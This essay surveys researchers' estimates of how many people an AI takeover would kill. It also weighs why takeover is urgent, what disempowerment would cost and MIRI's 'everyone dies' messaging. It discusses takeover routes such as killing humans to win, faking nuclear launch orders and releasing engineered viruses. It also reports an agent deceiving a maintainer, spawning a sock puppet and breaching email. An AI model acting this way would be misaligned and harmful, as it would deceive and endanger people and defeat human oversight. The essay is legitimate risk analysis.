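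Greenblatt's estimates have changed several times. In the 2023 discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs that had taken over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-in-three chance that, if they did, they would also kill the rest. Together these make the chance of extinction one in three. When a reader asked why the first figure was so high, Greenblatt lowered it to about a third. In a later edit, Greenblatt lowered it again to 20 per cent and put the chance that more than half of humanity would die at 40 per cent. In September 2025, in the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expected about half of all living people to die if AIs took over, and put the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. The 2023 figures left out outcomes in which AIs let everyone live to old age and then let humanity end, which the 2025 definition can count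 as extinction.

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris mostly agrees with the 2025 figures. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), he put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. If both are right, the average person alive today has slightly more than a one in six chance of being killed by a takeover that happens in the next decade. Greenblatt imagines that most of the deaths would come within a few years of the takeover, though full extinction could take much longer.

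The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful. Replying to Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he said that if humans are disempowered, the species will more likely than not still exist after 2100, and that he might put the chance at 80 per cent or more. He also thinks that in most such futures people would feel fairly comfortable with what had happened. John Clark Levin is much more pessimistic. He estimated in 2026 that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average.

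The blogger Scott Alexander divides the risk differently in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he sees a 30 per cent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The combined risk is 44 per cent, close to Christiano's 46. But Alexander's 30 per cent covers human dictators and nuclear war as well as partly misaligned AIs, so his numbers don't show how many people he expects a takeover to kill.

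Polls have also surveyed readers of the Effective Altruism Forum (*Quick polls on AGI doom*, December 2025) and attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk.

| Who and when | Conditional on | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 comment | Takeover | Billions of people die | About 50% |
| Christiano, April 2023 | Nothing | AI takeover | 22% |
| Christiano, April 2023 | Nothing | Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
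| Greenblatt, 2023 | Takeover | More than 99% of people die | 50%, later 20% |
| Greenblatt, later edit | Takeover | More than half of people die | 40% |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Takeover | Expected fatalities | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Takeover | Extinction | About 25% |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, December 2025 | AGI is built | Mass loss of life | Median 15% |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, December 2025 | AGI is built | Disempowerment without mass loss of life | Median 15% |
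| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Nothing | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| MacAskill, May 2026 | Disempowerment | Extinction by 2100 | Below 50%, perhaps 20% or less |
| Levin, 2026 | Takeover | Expected fatalities | About 89% |
| Alexander, 2026 | Current safety efforts | The first unstoppable AIs want to eliminate humanity | 20% |

These numbers are personal judgements. No AI has ever taken over, so none of these people has a track record of forecasting the consequences. Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Greenblatt called the 2025 notes low-effort and thought a better treatment of the subject ought to exist. *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, by Freitas Groff, relies less on intuition because it starts from historical comparisons,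 but deciding which past events resemble an AI takeover still requires judgement.

### How people could die even if AIs cared slightly

An AI that cares slightly about people would spare them if it had already won, was in no hurry and had no rivals. Christiano expects most of the danger to come from other situations. He ranked war between powerful AIs as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, followed by weak AIs killing people to win. He also thought AIs might want things that conflict with human survival. He considered all three more likely than an AI that cares nothing for people and kills them for their resources.

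The AIs would together lose almost nothing if they all delayed their expansion by a few days, but if only one waited, its rivals might take most of what it would have had. Unless the AIs agree to hold back together, one that stopped to move people into shelters could therefore lose the war.

An AI that is still fighting humans may also find it useful to kill them. It may threaten people to make them back down, then carry out the threat. Killing them may also be the only way to be sure that they won't bomb its data centres or build a competing AI. Caring about people a billionth as much as everything else would not stop it, because losing the fight would mean losing everything. Only an AI that made human survival one of its main aims would accept a noticeably worse chance of winning to spare people.

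Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Plotters often do best by keeping a coup bloodless. Readers objected that plotters avoid killing because they want a population to rule or fear sanctions from other countries, while an AI with enough robots would need neither subjects nor trade. One reader thought a rogue AI would release an engineered virus as soon as robots could keep its industry running. Greenblatt answered that coups are not especially bloody even under regimes that live on mineral wealth and need few of their citizens.

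The coup comparison is weak for an AI that can do without people, but Greenblatt separately argues that an AI can often gain power gradually, and that killing many people early would provoke a response it might not survive. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, AIs kill most people only at the end, when doing so hardly affects their chances of keeping power. Killing fewer people may also help an AI keep human allies while it still needs them, and killing 90 per cent of people might make it little safer than killing 30 per cent. These considerations favour human survival if the AI is patient and strong, but an AI that is strong enough to attack and too weak to win safely is much more dangerous.

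One reader suggested that such an AI might take a shortcut by faking orders to launch nuclear weapons, then rebuilding from whatever robots and factories survived. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of all people, with under a billion dying in the initial exchange, and he sees no strong argument that the resulting nuclear winter would kill far more. The reader then accepted that his information about nuclear winter was probably out of date.

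Failed attempts could kill many people too. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that a pandemic would help one of them, even if that AI never takes over. Developers usually replace their models before long, so an AI with goals of its own might prefer a small chance of success now to none later. Alexander makes this point when discussing the chance of a disaster that warns people in time. A safety measure that only delays the final takeover could still save lives by preventing earlier attacks. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise says the danger of mass death lies mainly in the transition to AI rule, and that a comfortable but powerless existence is a likely outcome afterward.

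An impatient AI might kill people even if it had no enemies, because sparing them could slow it down. A month's delay might reduce the value of what it wanted by one per cent, whereas a patient AI would lose about one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make takeover less likely. A takeover takes time, so an impatient AI has less to gain from one and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

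An AI might also care slightly about humans but never act on it. People and organisations rarely get round to things they care about only a billionth as much as their main work, even easy ones. An AI running an enormous industrial expansion might be better organised, so Greenblatt considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

Finally, an AI might care about humans in a way that is bad for them. Humans appear throughout its training, so it could come to want something specific from them, such as constant approval, and rebuild them to provide it. It might also hurt people to put pressure on another civilisation that cared about them, which could be worse than killing them. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to keep such motives after much reflection, because it would probably settle on wanting something less tied to the people alive at the time.

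### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt first considers industrial expansion, and gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have some reason to keep people alive, either their own kindness or a reward from someone else. There is a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason would not be enough, because of impatience, competition or neglect, so people are safe in about 70 per cent of cases (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). There is also perhaps a 30 per cent chance that AIs care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, which lowers the chance that their reason is not enough from 20 per cent to about 15. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, Greenblatt estimates a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction.

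Averaged across possible outcomes, an AI takeover is expected to kill about 30 per cent of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of that average. Outcomes in which a large share of people die but some survive add about 7, and outcomes with fewer deaths add about another 7.

Greenblatt estimates that AIs that actively want to kill or remake people add an 8 per cent chance of many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

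The three extinction figures, 15, 4 and 5 per cent, add up to 24, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases about 35 per cent of people die. If *X* is the chance of extinction and *d* is the share of people who die when there are survivors, expected fatalities are

*X* + (1 − *X*) × *d* = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Greenblatt does not derive the 35 per cent, but the earlier figures give a roughly similar result. If the three causes are independent, about 71 per cent of people survive industrial expansion, 75 per cent of those survive the takeover, and about 93 per cent of those remaining escape AIs with harmful wishes, which leaves about half of humanity alive.

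Some inputs affect the result much more than others. The table below shows what happens when one input changes at a time and the rest of the calculation keeps its proportions.

| Input | Greenblatt's value | Changed to | Expected fatalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | | About 50% |
| AIs have at least a slight reason to keep people alive | 85% | 50% | About 65% |
| AIs have at least a slight reason to keep people alive | 85% | 15% | About 80% |
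| A slight reason is not enough | 20% | 40% | About 57% |
| People who die in the takeover itself | 25% | 5% | About 37% |
| People who die in the takeover itself | 25% | 50% | About 67% |
| AIs' own wishes about humans lead to many deaths | 8% | 16% | About 54% |

The expected death toll depends mainly on whether AIs have a slight reason to spare people and on how many people the takeover itself kills. Doubling the danger from AIs with harmful wishes adds only a few percentage points. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AIs have such a reason at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, counting 1 per cent for values from training, 1 per cent for trade with humans elsewhere in reality, and 5 to 10 per cent for aliens. With Greenblatt's other estimates unchanged, that lower chance raises expected fatalities to about 80 per cent.

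Greenblatt later gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs care enough by themselves to give up a ten-billionth of their resources, and a 75 per cent chance that others would offer them that much in trade. The second figure assumes that AIs care about such trade and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent (1 − 0.65 × 0.25), close to the 85 per cent in the notes. But Greenblatt accepts that they are linked. If humans who thought carefully about it would not bother to rescue other humans, that would be a reason to expect less from both AIs and trading partners. Because of this link, and because the 75 per cent assumes that AIs respond to offers of trade at all, 85 per cent looks somewhat high.

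Greenblatt became less optimistic and raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25 to about 35 per cent. In the same comment, Greenblatt put the chance of something like extinction at about 25 per cent. If that figure also refers to industrial expansion alone, the total chance of extinction rises to about a third and expected fatalities to about 57 per cent. Part of Greenblatt's change came from doubt about what should count as extinction.

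### Why Levin expects far more deaths

Levin thinks AI will probably kill either very few people or practically everyone. In his overall forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, he puts a 63 per cent chance on superintelligence killing fewer than 1 per cent of people. He puts 29 per cent on extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, and 8 per cent on anything in between.

Levin does not show how these figures produce 89 per cent expected fatalities given takeover. They do if all the outcomes in the 29 and 8 per cent are takeovers, none in the 63 per cent are, and half of humanity dies on average in the 8 per cent. Takeover then has a probability of 37 per cent, and expected fatalities are (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89 per cent. On this reading, every takeover kills at least 1 per cent of people, whereas Greenblatt and MacAskill both allow for takeovers that kill almost nobody.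 If ten of Levin's 63 percentage points were such takeovers, his expected fatalities would fall to about 70 per cent. Much of the difference between his estimate and Greenblatt's may therefore come from which futures he counts as takeovers.

The rest of the disagreement between Levin and Greenblatt is about whether people could still fight back. Levin argues that humans who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or force it to exterminate them. On this view, industry could kill billions as a by-product and leave the rest alive only under two conditions. Humans would have to lose all power almost at once, and the AI would have to care enough to take power without killing people but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident. Greenblatt's calculation allows for a period in which AIs have already won and human resistance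 no longer threatens them. If Levin is right that this period would come too late to save anyone, it matters much less whether the AI cares slightly about people.

Levin also argues that defences tend to fail suddenly. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths down until they are overwhelmed, when deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Against a superintelligence, people would depend on armies, hospitals, electricity and factories all at once, so losing any of these could expose them to the rest of the attack. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only about half the passengers.

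Levin's examples of a plane crash and an overwhelmed hospital system are better evidence for a sharp rise in deaths than for extinction. Passengers on a plane all crash together, but humanity is spread across a planet, and most of a population can survive when its hospitals are overwhelmed. Levin's stronger point is that a superintelligence might soon be able to kill humanity many times over. It would then have to choose to stop before everyone was dead, and many of the weapons it could use, such as self-copying robots, would not run out by themselves.

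Levin's final argument is that when current models defy people, they usually seem confused or slip into a malicious character, and rarely look like careful planners. He therefore expects some misaligned superintelligences to kill everyone even when this is risky and does them no good. Such an AI would not calculate how few galaxies it would lose by sparing people. This is a fair objection to arguments that assume a calculating AI, but erratic behavior could also reduce the expected deaths, because an erratic AI is more likely to reveal itself before it can take over.

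In the discussion of Hutchinson's essay, a participant who mostly agreed with Greenblatt's notes found a death rate near 35 per cent implausible, and thought takeovers would more likely kill either under 5 or over 95 per cent of people. Such a split does not by itself raise the average. If half of all takeovers killed nobody and half killed everyone, expected fatalities would be 50 per cent, the same as if every takeover killed half of all people.

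### Polls that separate death from disempowerment

*Quick polls on AGI doom* asked what people mean when they give a probability of doom. A survey of thousands of AI experts had not distinguished extinction from disempowerment. Respondents to the poll chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The scenarios ranged from a suffering catastrophe and extinction, through a thousand people kept for ever in a space station, to AI rule under which everyone quickly becomes better off. About 80 per cent of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

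Twelve people answered the question about mass loss of life, and their median estimate was 15 per cent. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15 per cent, but the later questions drew only five to seven answers each. The equal medians match Christiano's view that about half of takeovers would kill most people, though this may be a coincidence, because the sample is tiny and AI could also cause mass death without taking over. One respondent put mass death at 15 per cent and disempowerment without it at 60 per cent, so that person's probability of doom could be 15 or 75 per cent, depending on whether disempowerment alone counts as doom. Another rejected the middle scenarios, arguing that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead.

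The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5 to 95 per cent with a mean of 34. Some explained how they had read the question. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad. Another thought extinction would be fairly hard to cause and expected it mainly from the side effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. A third thought extinction would be quite likely if humans lost control.

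The people who answered mostly work on existential risk, so they are more worried than AI experts in general. A critic of the survey estimated that the organisers had invited people from a circle that represents only about 30 per cent of thinking about the subject. Forecasts varied even more in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together a less selective group of subject experts and people with strong records of forecasting other events. The middle 90 per cent of their non-zero estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

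## Why these researchers still treat takeover as urgent

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about an even chance of killing billions of people. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he explained that he has not spent much time on that estimate because the exact figure hardly affects how much he cares about AI risk. He considers a risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. He also wants humanity to build an excellent and flourishing civilisation, which people might never do under AI rule even if they all lived. He believes that humanity could not reverse a takeover and, more recently, that one may happen within three years.

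Greenblatt takes a similar view, which a participant in the same discussion summed up as the belief that a takeover is "obviously really bad and scary" whether or not it kills everyone. Greenblatt endorsed the summary and hoped that nobody's worry about AI depended on whether everyone would die.

### Billions of deaths

A person needs no unusual moral theory to find the likely death toll alarming. They need only believe that a takeover is reasonably likely, that it would kill a large share of the people alive, and that people can make it less likely. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt turns these beliefs into a number of deaths, but the multiplication is simple. If 8.2 billion people are alive, the expected numbers are:

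| Chance of takeover | A quarter of people die | Half die | Nine-tenths die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 million | 41 million | 74 million |
| 10% | 205 million | 410 million | 738 million |
| 22% | 451 million | 902 million | 1.6 billion |

The last row uses Christiano's 2023 estimate of the chance of takeover and ranges from about 0.45 to 1.6 billion expected deaths. For comparison, about 60 million people die each year from all causes, roughly 600,000 of them from malaria. Even the smallest number in the table exceeds thirty years of malaria deaths.

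The argument is most vulnerable on the chance of takeover, because people's estimates of that chance differ by factors of hundreds or more, while raising the share of humanity killed from a quarter to nine-tenths multiplies the toll by less than four. Greenblatt once questioned Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who he understood to see about a one in a million chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone by 2032. Greenblatt could think of several reasons for so low a figure. Achiam might expect no AI as good as the best human experts by then, or think that misalignment would cause only limited trouble, or expect AIs to leave survivors if they took over. Someone who holds only the last of these beliefs still has good reason to fear a takeover. But if takeover itself had a one in a million chance, it would account for at most 8,200 expected deaths.

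The case for acting also depends on whether people can reduce the risk, and these researchers think they can. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that AIs built by humans would take over at about 50 per cent if people made no effort to prevent it, and at 15 per cent given the efforts he expected. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under the most ambitious plan and 75 per cent with almost no dedicated effort. Effort may not explain the whole gap, because a world willing to adopt the ambitious plan would probably be more careful in other ways too. But even a reduction of one percentage point would save between 21 and 74 million lives in expectation.

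### A quarter of humanity or nine-tenths

In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt claims that someone who once expected a takeover to kill 90 per cent of people, and now expects it to kill 25 per cent, probably shouldn't change what they do very much. He says the same about someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction falls from 90 to 10 per cent.

People with very different estimates of how many would die in a takeover agree that the answer should affect few decisions. Levin, who expects 89 per cent of people to die, does not think the difference should guide action on most worldviews. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, is almost certain that AIs will take over if companies build superintelligence soon, but gives only a 10 to 30 per cent chance that everyone would then die. Nesov doesn't think decisions depend on that figure either. In the discussion of the Redwood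 Research notes, a critic who doubted that either kindness or trade would save people also thought few decisions depended on the question.

The claim holds up well for deciding whether takeover belongs among the world's most pressing problems. The expected toll is 1.6 billion deaths at 90 per cent and 450 million at 25, a 3.6-fold difference, but both tolls are enormous. Someone who would work on the problem at the higher toll would presumably also work on it at the lower one, unless they had found something almost as important to do.

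Other dangers from AI may be almost as important. Christiano's 2023 estimates include a 9 per cent chance that most people die for reasons other than takeover, such as a more destructive war, during the upheaval that powerful AI brings. If "most" means anything from half of humanity to all of it, that is 370 to 740 million expected deaths. If a takeover would kill a quarter of people, the expected deaths from takeover are 450 million, about as many as from these other causes. They are at least twice as many if it would kill nine-tenths. An estimate of how many people a takeover would kill therefore helps someone decide how to divide money between preventing takeover and preventing war.

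The claim is also weaker for close choices about timing. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point but delays medical advances that would have saved 40 million people. If a takeover kills a quarter of humanity, the measure saves 21 million lives in expectation, fewer than the delay loses. If a takeover kills nine-tenths, the measure saves 74 million. Someone who counts only the lives of people alive today should reject the measure in the first case and adopt it in the second. A longtermist who expects AIs to waste the future would probably adopt it in both, because on that view the deaths are a small part of what a takeover would destroy.

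### A comfortable life on a sliver of the universe

Greenblatt expects a takeover to make the future much less good even if humans survive, because AIs would decide what to do with nearly all the resources within reach. Nesov describes this loss in more detail in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, without assuming that the AIs would be cruel. Farm animals suffer because people want something from them and get it more cheaply by treating them badly. A superintelligence would want nothing from humans, so if it cared about them even slightly, it could give them as good a life as their share of resources allowed.

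For Nesov, the harm is that this share would be tiny and would never grow. About four billion galaxies are within reach, and humanity is the only known civilisation in a position to claim them. Nesov would consider humanity permanently disempowered even if it received a whole galaxy. Because thinking takes matter and energy, no human or descendant of humans could ever grow into the equal of the AIs in charge. After the stars have burned out, a civilisation with few resources would also have to shrink or end sooner than one with many.

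Nesov concludes that humanity should be willing to wait a very long time to build AI. An AI built within ten years might leave people a sliver of the universe, while people who spent a thousand years learning how to build one safely might keep most of it. Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts one part in five billion of the universe out of reach supports this. At that rate, humanity would lose about one part in five million over a thousand years, far less than it would lose by disempowerment.

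But other dangers could destroy humanity during those thousand years. Nesov replies that humans cause nearly all of these dangers, and that a civilisation able to stop everyone from building superintelligence could probably prevent them too. That doesn't seem to follow, because governments might be able to control the few factories that make advanced AI chips and still fail to control every laboratory that could make a dangerous virus.

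It is also hard to say who would suffer the loss Nesov describes. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars would give each person now alive about twelve stars, and few people would feel deprived. The outcome would be a catastrophe only if it matters that vastly more people could have lived, or lived far larger lives, and if humans would probably have used the other galaxies better than AIs would. Humanity's treatment of farm animals is a reason to doubt the second condition, as is the possibility that a few ruthless people would have controlled the AIs.

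Greenblatt raised a similar doubt in 2023, finding it plausible that the universe would eventually look much the same whether humans or AIs ended up in control, because different civilisations might trade with one another until each had influence over the whole. Greenblatt still thought alignment mattered. On this theory, humans have more to trade if they succeed at alignment, and people alive today still have to get through whatever happens before things settle down.

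### Would AI rule be bad?

Christiano expects AI rule to be pretty bad on average, but he concedes that it need not be terrible.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* that it could be good, from an impartial ethical perspective, for humans to lose power gradually and peacefully. Economic growth and new technology have often made one group less powerful relative to others. The aristocracy, for example, lost influence during the industrial revolution, and most people today do not regret it.

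The comparison counters the assumption that a loss of relative power is always a harm. But dukes lost influence to other humans, who wanted most of the same things from life, and the dukes' children could become bankers or manufacturers. People who lose power to AIs may have no similar way to regain it. *Gradual Disempowerment* also stresses that humans would lose power everywhere and permanently, whereas the aristocracy declined within a society that could keep changing. Barnett was defending a gradual and peaceful loss of power, so his argument doesn't support AIs seizing power, which is what Greenblatt means by takeover.

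Christiano's other objection to AI rule applies however good the AIs would be. In his November 2026 lectures, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called a takeover "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination" even if nobody dies. Anyone who tried to stop the AIs, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

A takeover would leave humans with less power than private citizens have now. Most people live good lives as private citizens, as a sceptic might point out, but they can also join with others to replace the leaders who command the army. After a takeover, no group of humans could do anything similar. How bad this is depends on how much people value governing themselves, apart from the benefits it brings. Many colonised peoples fought for independence without assurance that it would make them richer, which suggests that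 they valued self-government a good deal.

### No way back

In 2023 Christiano said he considered the world reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover. If a plague killed most people, the survivors could have children and rebuild, but after an AI takeover, humans would regain control only if the AIs chose to return it. People therefore have to prepare before there is proof that a takeover will happen.

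A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity may be too weak to succeed. In many of the futures where an all-powerful AI eventually appears, people would already have survived an earlier attempt and would know what they were facing. This is a good reason to doubt that the first serious failure must be the last, but a warning helps only if people notice it and have time to respond.

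In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that AI companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect that things are going wrong and react properly.

There have already been some warning signs. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), an article in Forbes Australia, reports that Christiano described in his lectures the UK AI Security Institute's safety evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude. To complete a task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and supported its request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent was trying to finish a task, not seize power, so the incident is poor evidence that AIs want to rule, but better evidence that they will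 deceive people who stand between them and a goal. Christiano expects a more capable AI to become dangerous in this way.

### Christiano's three-year warning

For most of his career, Christiano worried about takeover without predicting that it would come soon. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. But in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

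Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this could happen within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, better AIs would do more and better research, which would produce still better AIs. If this feedback is strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power, he thinks six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. He expects the result to be superintelligence.

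Christiano also argues that an agent trained to get as much reward as it can might learn to seek power, undermine human control and cover its tracks. He had long considered this a theoretical possibility, and he thinks recent incidents show that it is more than that. If developers build superintelligence without much better alignment methods, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

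His estimates rose quickly during the autumn.

| When | Period | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Next year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Next three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | Next three years, with the fastest possible development | About 50% |
| November 2026 | Next year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| November 2026 | Next year, if developers race ahead without precautions | Significantly more than 10% |

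Field reports that he spoke in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and of meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He hopes governments will slow development, but told the audience that the risk would remain exceptionally high even if they did. A few days later he told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he changed his mind partly because systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

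The figures are rough and some rest on different assumptions, so the rise from 4 to about 10 per cent is less precise than it looks. Christiano had warned in September that his numbers described his belief and did not come from a stable model. Still, a 10 per cent risk each year for three years comes to 27 per cent, nearly double what he estimated two months earlier.

He also told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Newsweek). Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, kills about a quarter of Canadians. A 50% chance of takeover and a 50% chance of dying if one happens also give a one-in-four chance of death. His remark is therefore plausible if development continues at full speed, or if he was including takeovers after the three years and other kinds of AI accident.

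The prediction that takeover could come soon is the part of the case for urgency that events could most easily disprove. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers that a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress more than he expects. He also leaves some room for the view that AI will spread slowly, like an ordinary technology. Fully automating research might also fail to produce the feedback Christiano describes, and Christiano calls the evidence on this very uncertain. A takeover thirty years away could still be just as deadly, but researchers would have time to improve their methods and governments to agree on rules.

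Christiano thinks companies must take some precautions without waiting for a clearer answer. Companies might want to slow down once they see their AIs becoming dangerous, but if thieves can steal the models or the methods behind them, a rival could race ahead. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. He admits few people share this view.

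### What is left for people now alive

Most of Nesov's argument carries little weight for a reader who cares only about people now alive, because someone who expects to live another fifty years has little use for four billion galaxies. But deaths in a takeover would matter just as much to that reader, and so would the loss of self-government during the survivors' lives. The survivors might also suffer badly under AIs with harmful goals.

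The date of a takeover matters more to someone concerned with people alive today than to a longtermist. If AIs took over in 2100, most of today's adults would already have died of other causes. If they took over next year, nearly everyone now alive would be at risk. With a 10 per cent chance of takeover next year and a 50 per cent chance of dying if it happens, the average person has a 5 per cent chance of being killed by it. That is about seven times the ordinary risk of dying in a year, which is roughly 0.7 per cent worldwide. If Christiano's estimates are roughly right, takeover is therefore urgent even without considering the far future.

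The irreversibility of a takeover adds less to the person-affecting case, because people who die of old age or disease while waiting for AI to produce better medicine are also lost for good. Someone who cares only about living people has to weigh those deaths against the deaths from a takeover, so the result depends heavily on the share of people a takeover would kill.

Nesov is suspicious of people who want AI quickly to extend their lives. They could instead sign up for cryonics, which would freeze their bodies when they die, and hope that a safer AI revives them later. Since hardly anyone does this, Nesov doubts that many people take the argument for life extension seriously. One reader replied that cryonics might not work, since nobody can yet revive a frozen mouse. Nesov answered that a superintelligence might reconstruct a mind from the structure left in a damaged brain. Perhaps it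 could, but doubts like the reader's are enough to explain why people who badly want to live longer don't sign up.

### Preparing for survivors

Expecting survivors does make two kinds of work more attractive. The first is making a takeover, and any failed attempts before it, less deadly, which would be pointless if everyone were certain to die in the end.

Work to reduce deaths in a takeover could save many lives if some people can survive one. In Greenblatt's calculation, cutting the share of people who die in the takeover itself from 25 to 5 per cent lowers expected fatalities from about 50 to 37 per cent. With a 22 per cent chance of takeover, that would save about 230 million people in expectation. Lowering the chance of takeover from 22 to about 16 per cent would save as many. Obvious candidates for this work are defences against engineered pandemics and safeguards against faked orders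 to launch nuclear weapons. Both would also help if AI led to a war between humans. Neither would restore human control, so a longtermist would much prefer to lower the chance of takeover.

The other kind of work tries to influence what AIs want in case humans fail to control them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, has spent years trying to reduce the suffering AI might cause, using approaches that do not depend on alignment. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has written a series of project ideas that includes such backup plans.

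One aim is to give AIs goals that others can easily live with. An AI that values each extra galaxy less than the last, or dislikes gambles, has less reason to risk a war for total control. Researchers could test current models' attitudes to risk, then see whether further training changes their choices in situations the training did not cover. Another idea is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it would also care about something harmless and an enemy could threaten that instead of people. If the enemy carried out the threat, nobody would get hurt.

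Developers might also try to give AIs a firm dislike of killing people, hoping it would survive even if the rest of the training failed. Soares would object that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. The attempt could also backfire, because an AI that cares more about humans may care about them in the wrong way. In Greenblatt's calculation, raising the chance that AIs have a reason to keep people alive from 85 to 95 per cent would lower expected fatalities by about four percentage points. Doubling the danger from AIs with harmful wishes about humans would raise expected fatalities by about the same amount, so training that did both would leave them roughly unchanged.

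## The dispute over telling the public that everyone would die

In May 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a campaign to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. MIRI wanted politicians to understand the "central truth" that "building misaligned smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone, including their children". Greenblatt objected to the word "everyone", arguing that a takeover would probably leave survivors and that a group that promises the plain truth should not say otherwise.

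Greenblatt also thought the correction would make little difference to how much most people should want to prevent a takeover. The argument is about honesty, and about whether listeners would still believe the rest of the case if they found out that part of it was wrong.

### Soares and the charge of misleading people

The dispute had begun a year earlier, in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* Christiano had said that the chance of a takeover killing billions was closer to 50 than to 99 per cent. Soares replied that he had not thought much about whether humans would end up on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or nowhere at all. Their fate mattered little to him compared with the cosmic endowment, all the stars and galaxies humanity could one day reach. A reader pointed out that Soares had changed the subject from whether AI would kill us, and now seemed to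 be arguing that the outcome would be pretty bad even if it didn't.

Another commenter said the change mattered because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Yudkowsky was telling podcast audiences that death was nearly certain, and many people thought Soares was saying the same. If the claim was false, it would scare people into working for a goal that mattered much more to Soares than to them. The commenter worried that Soares might have accepted a convenient claim without checking it as carefully as he would have checked an inconvenient one, but did not accuse him of lying. By the same standard, climate activists should not say that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone.

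Soares answered that his post was only meant to show that an AI with no interest in people would kill them, and he added a note at the top to make that clear. Whether real AIs would be so indifferent was a separate question, which he did not want to argue there. That is a fair defence of the post, but the commenter was also asking about the impression that Soares and Yudkowsky were giving the public.

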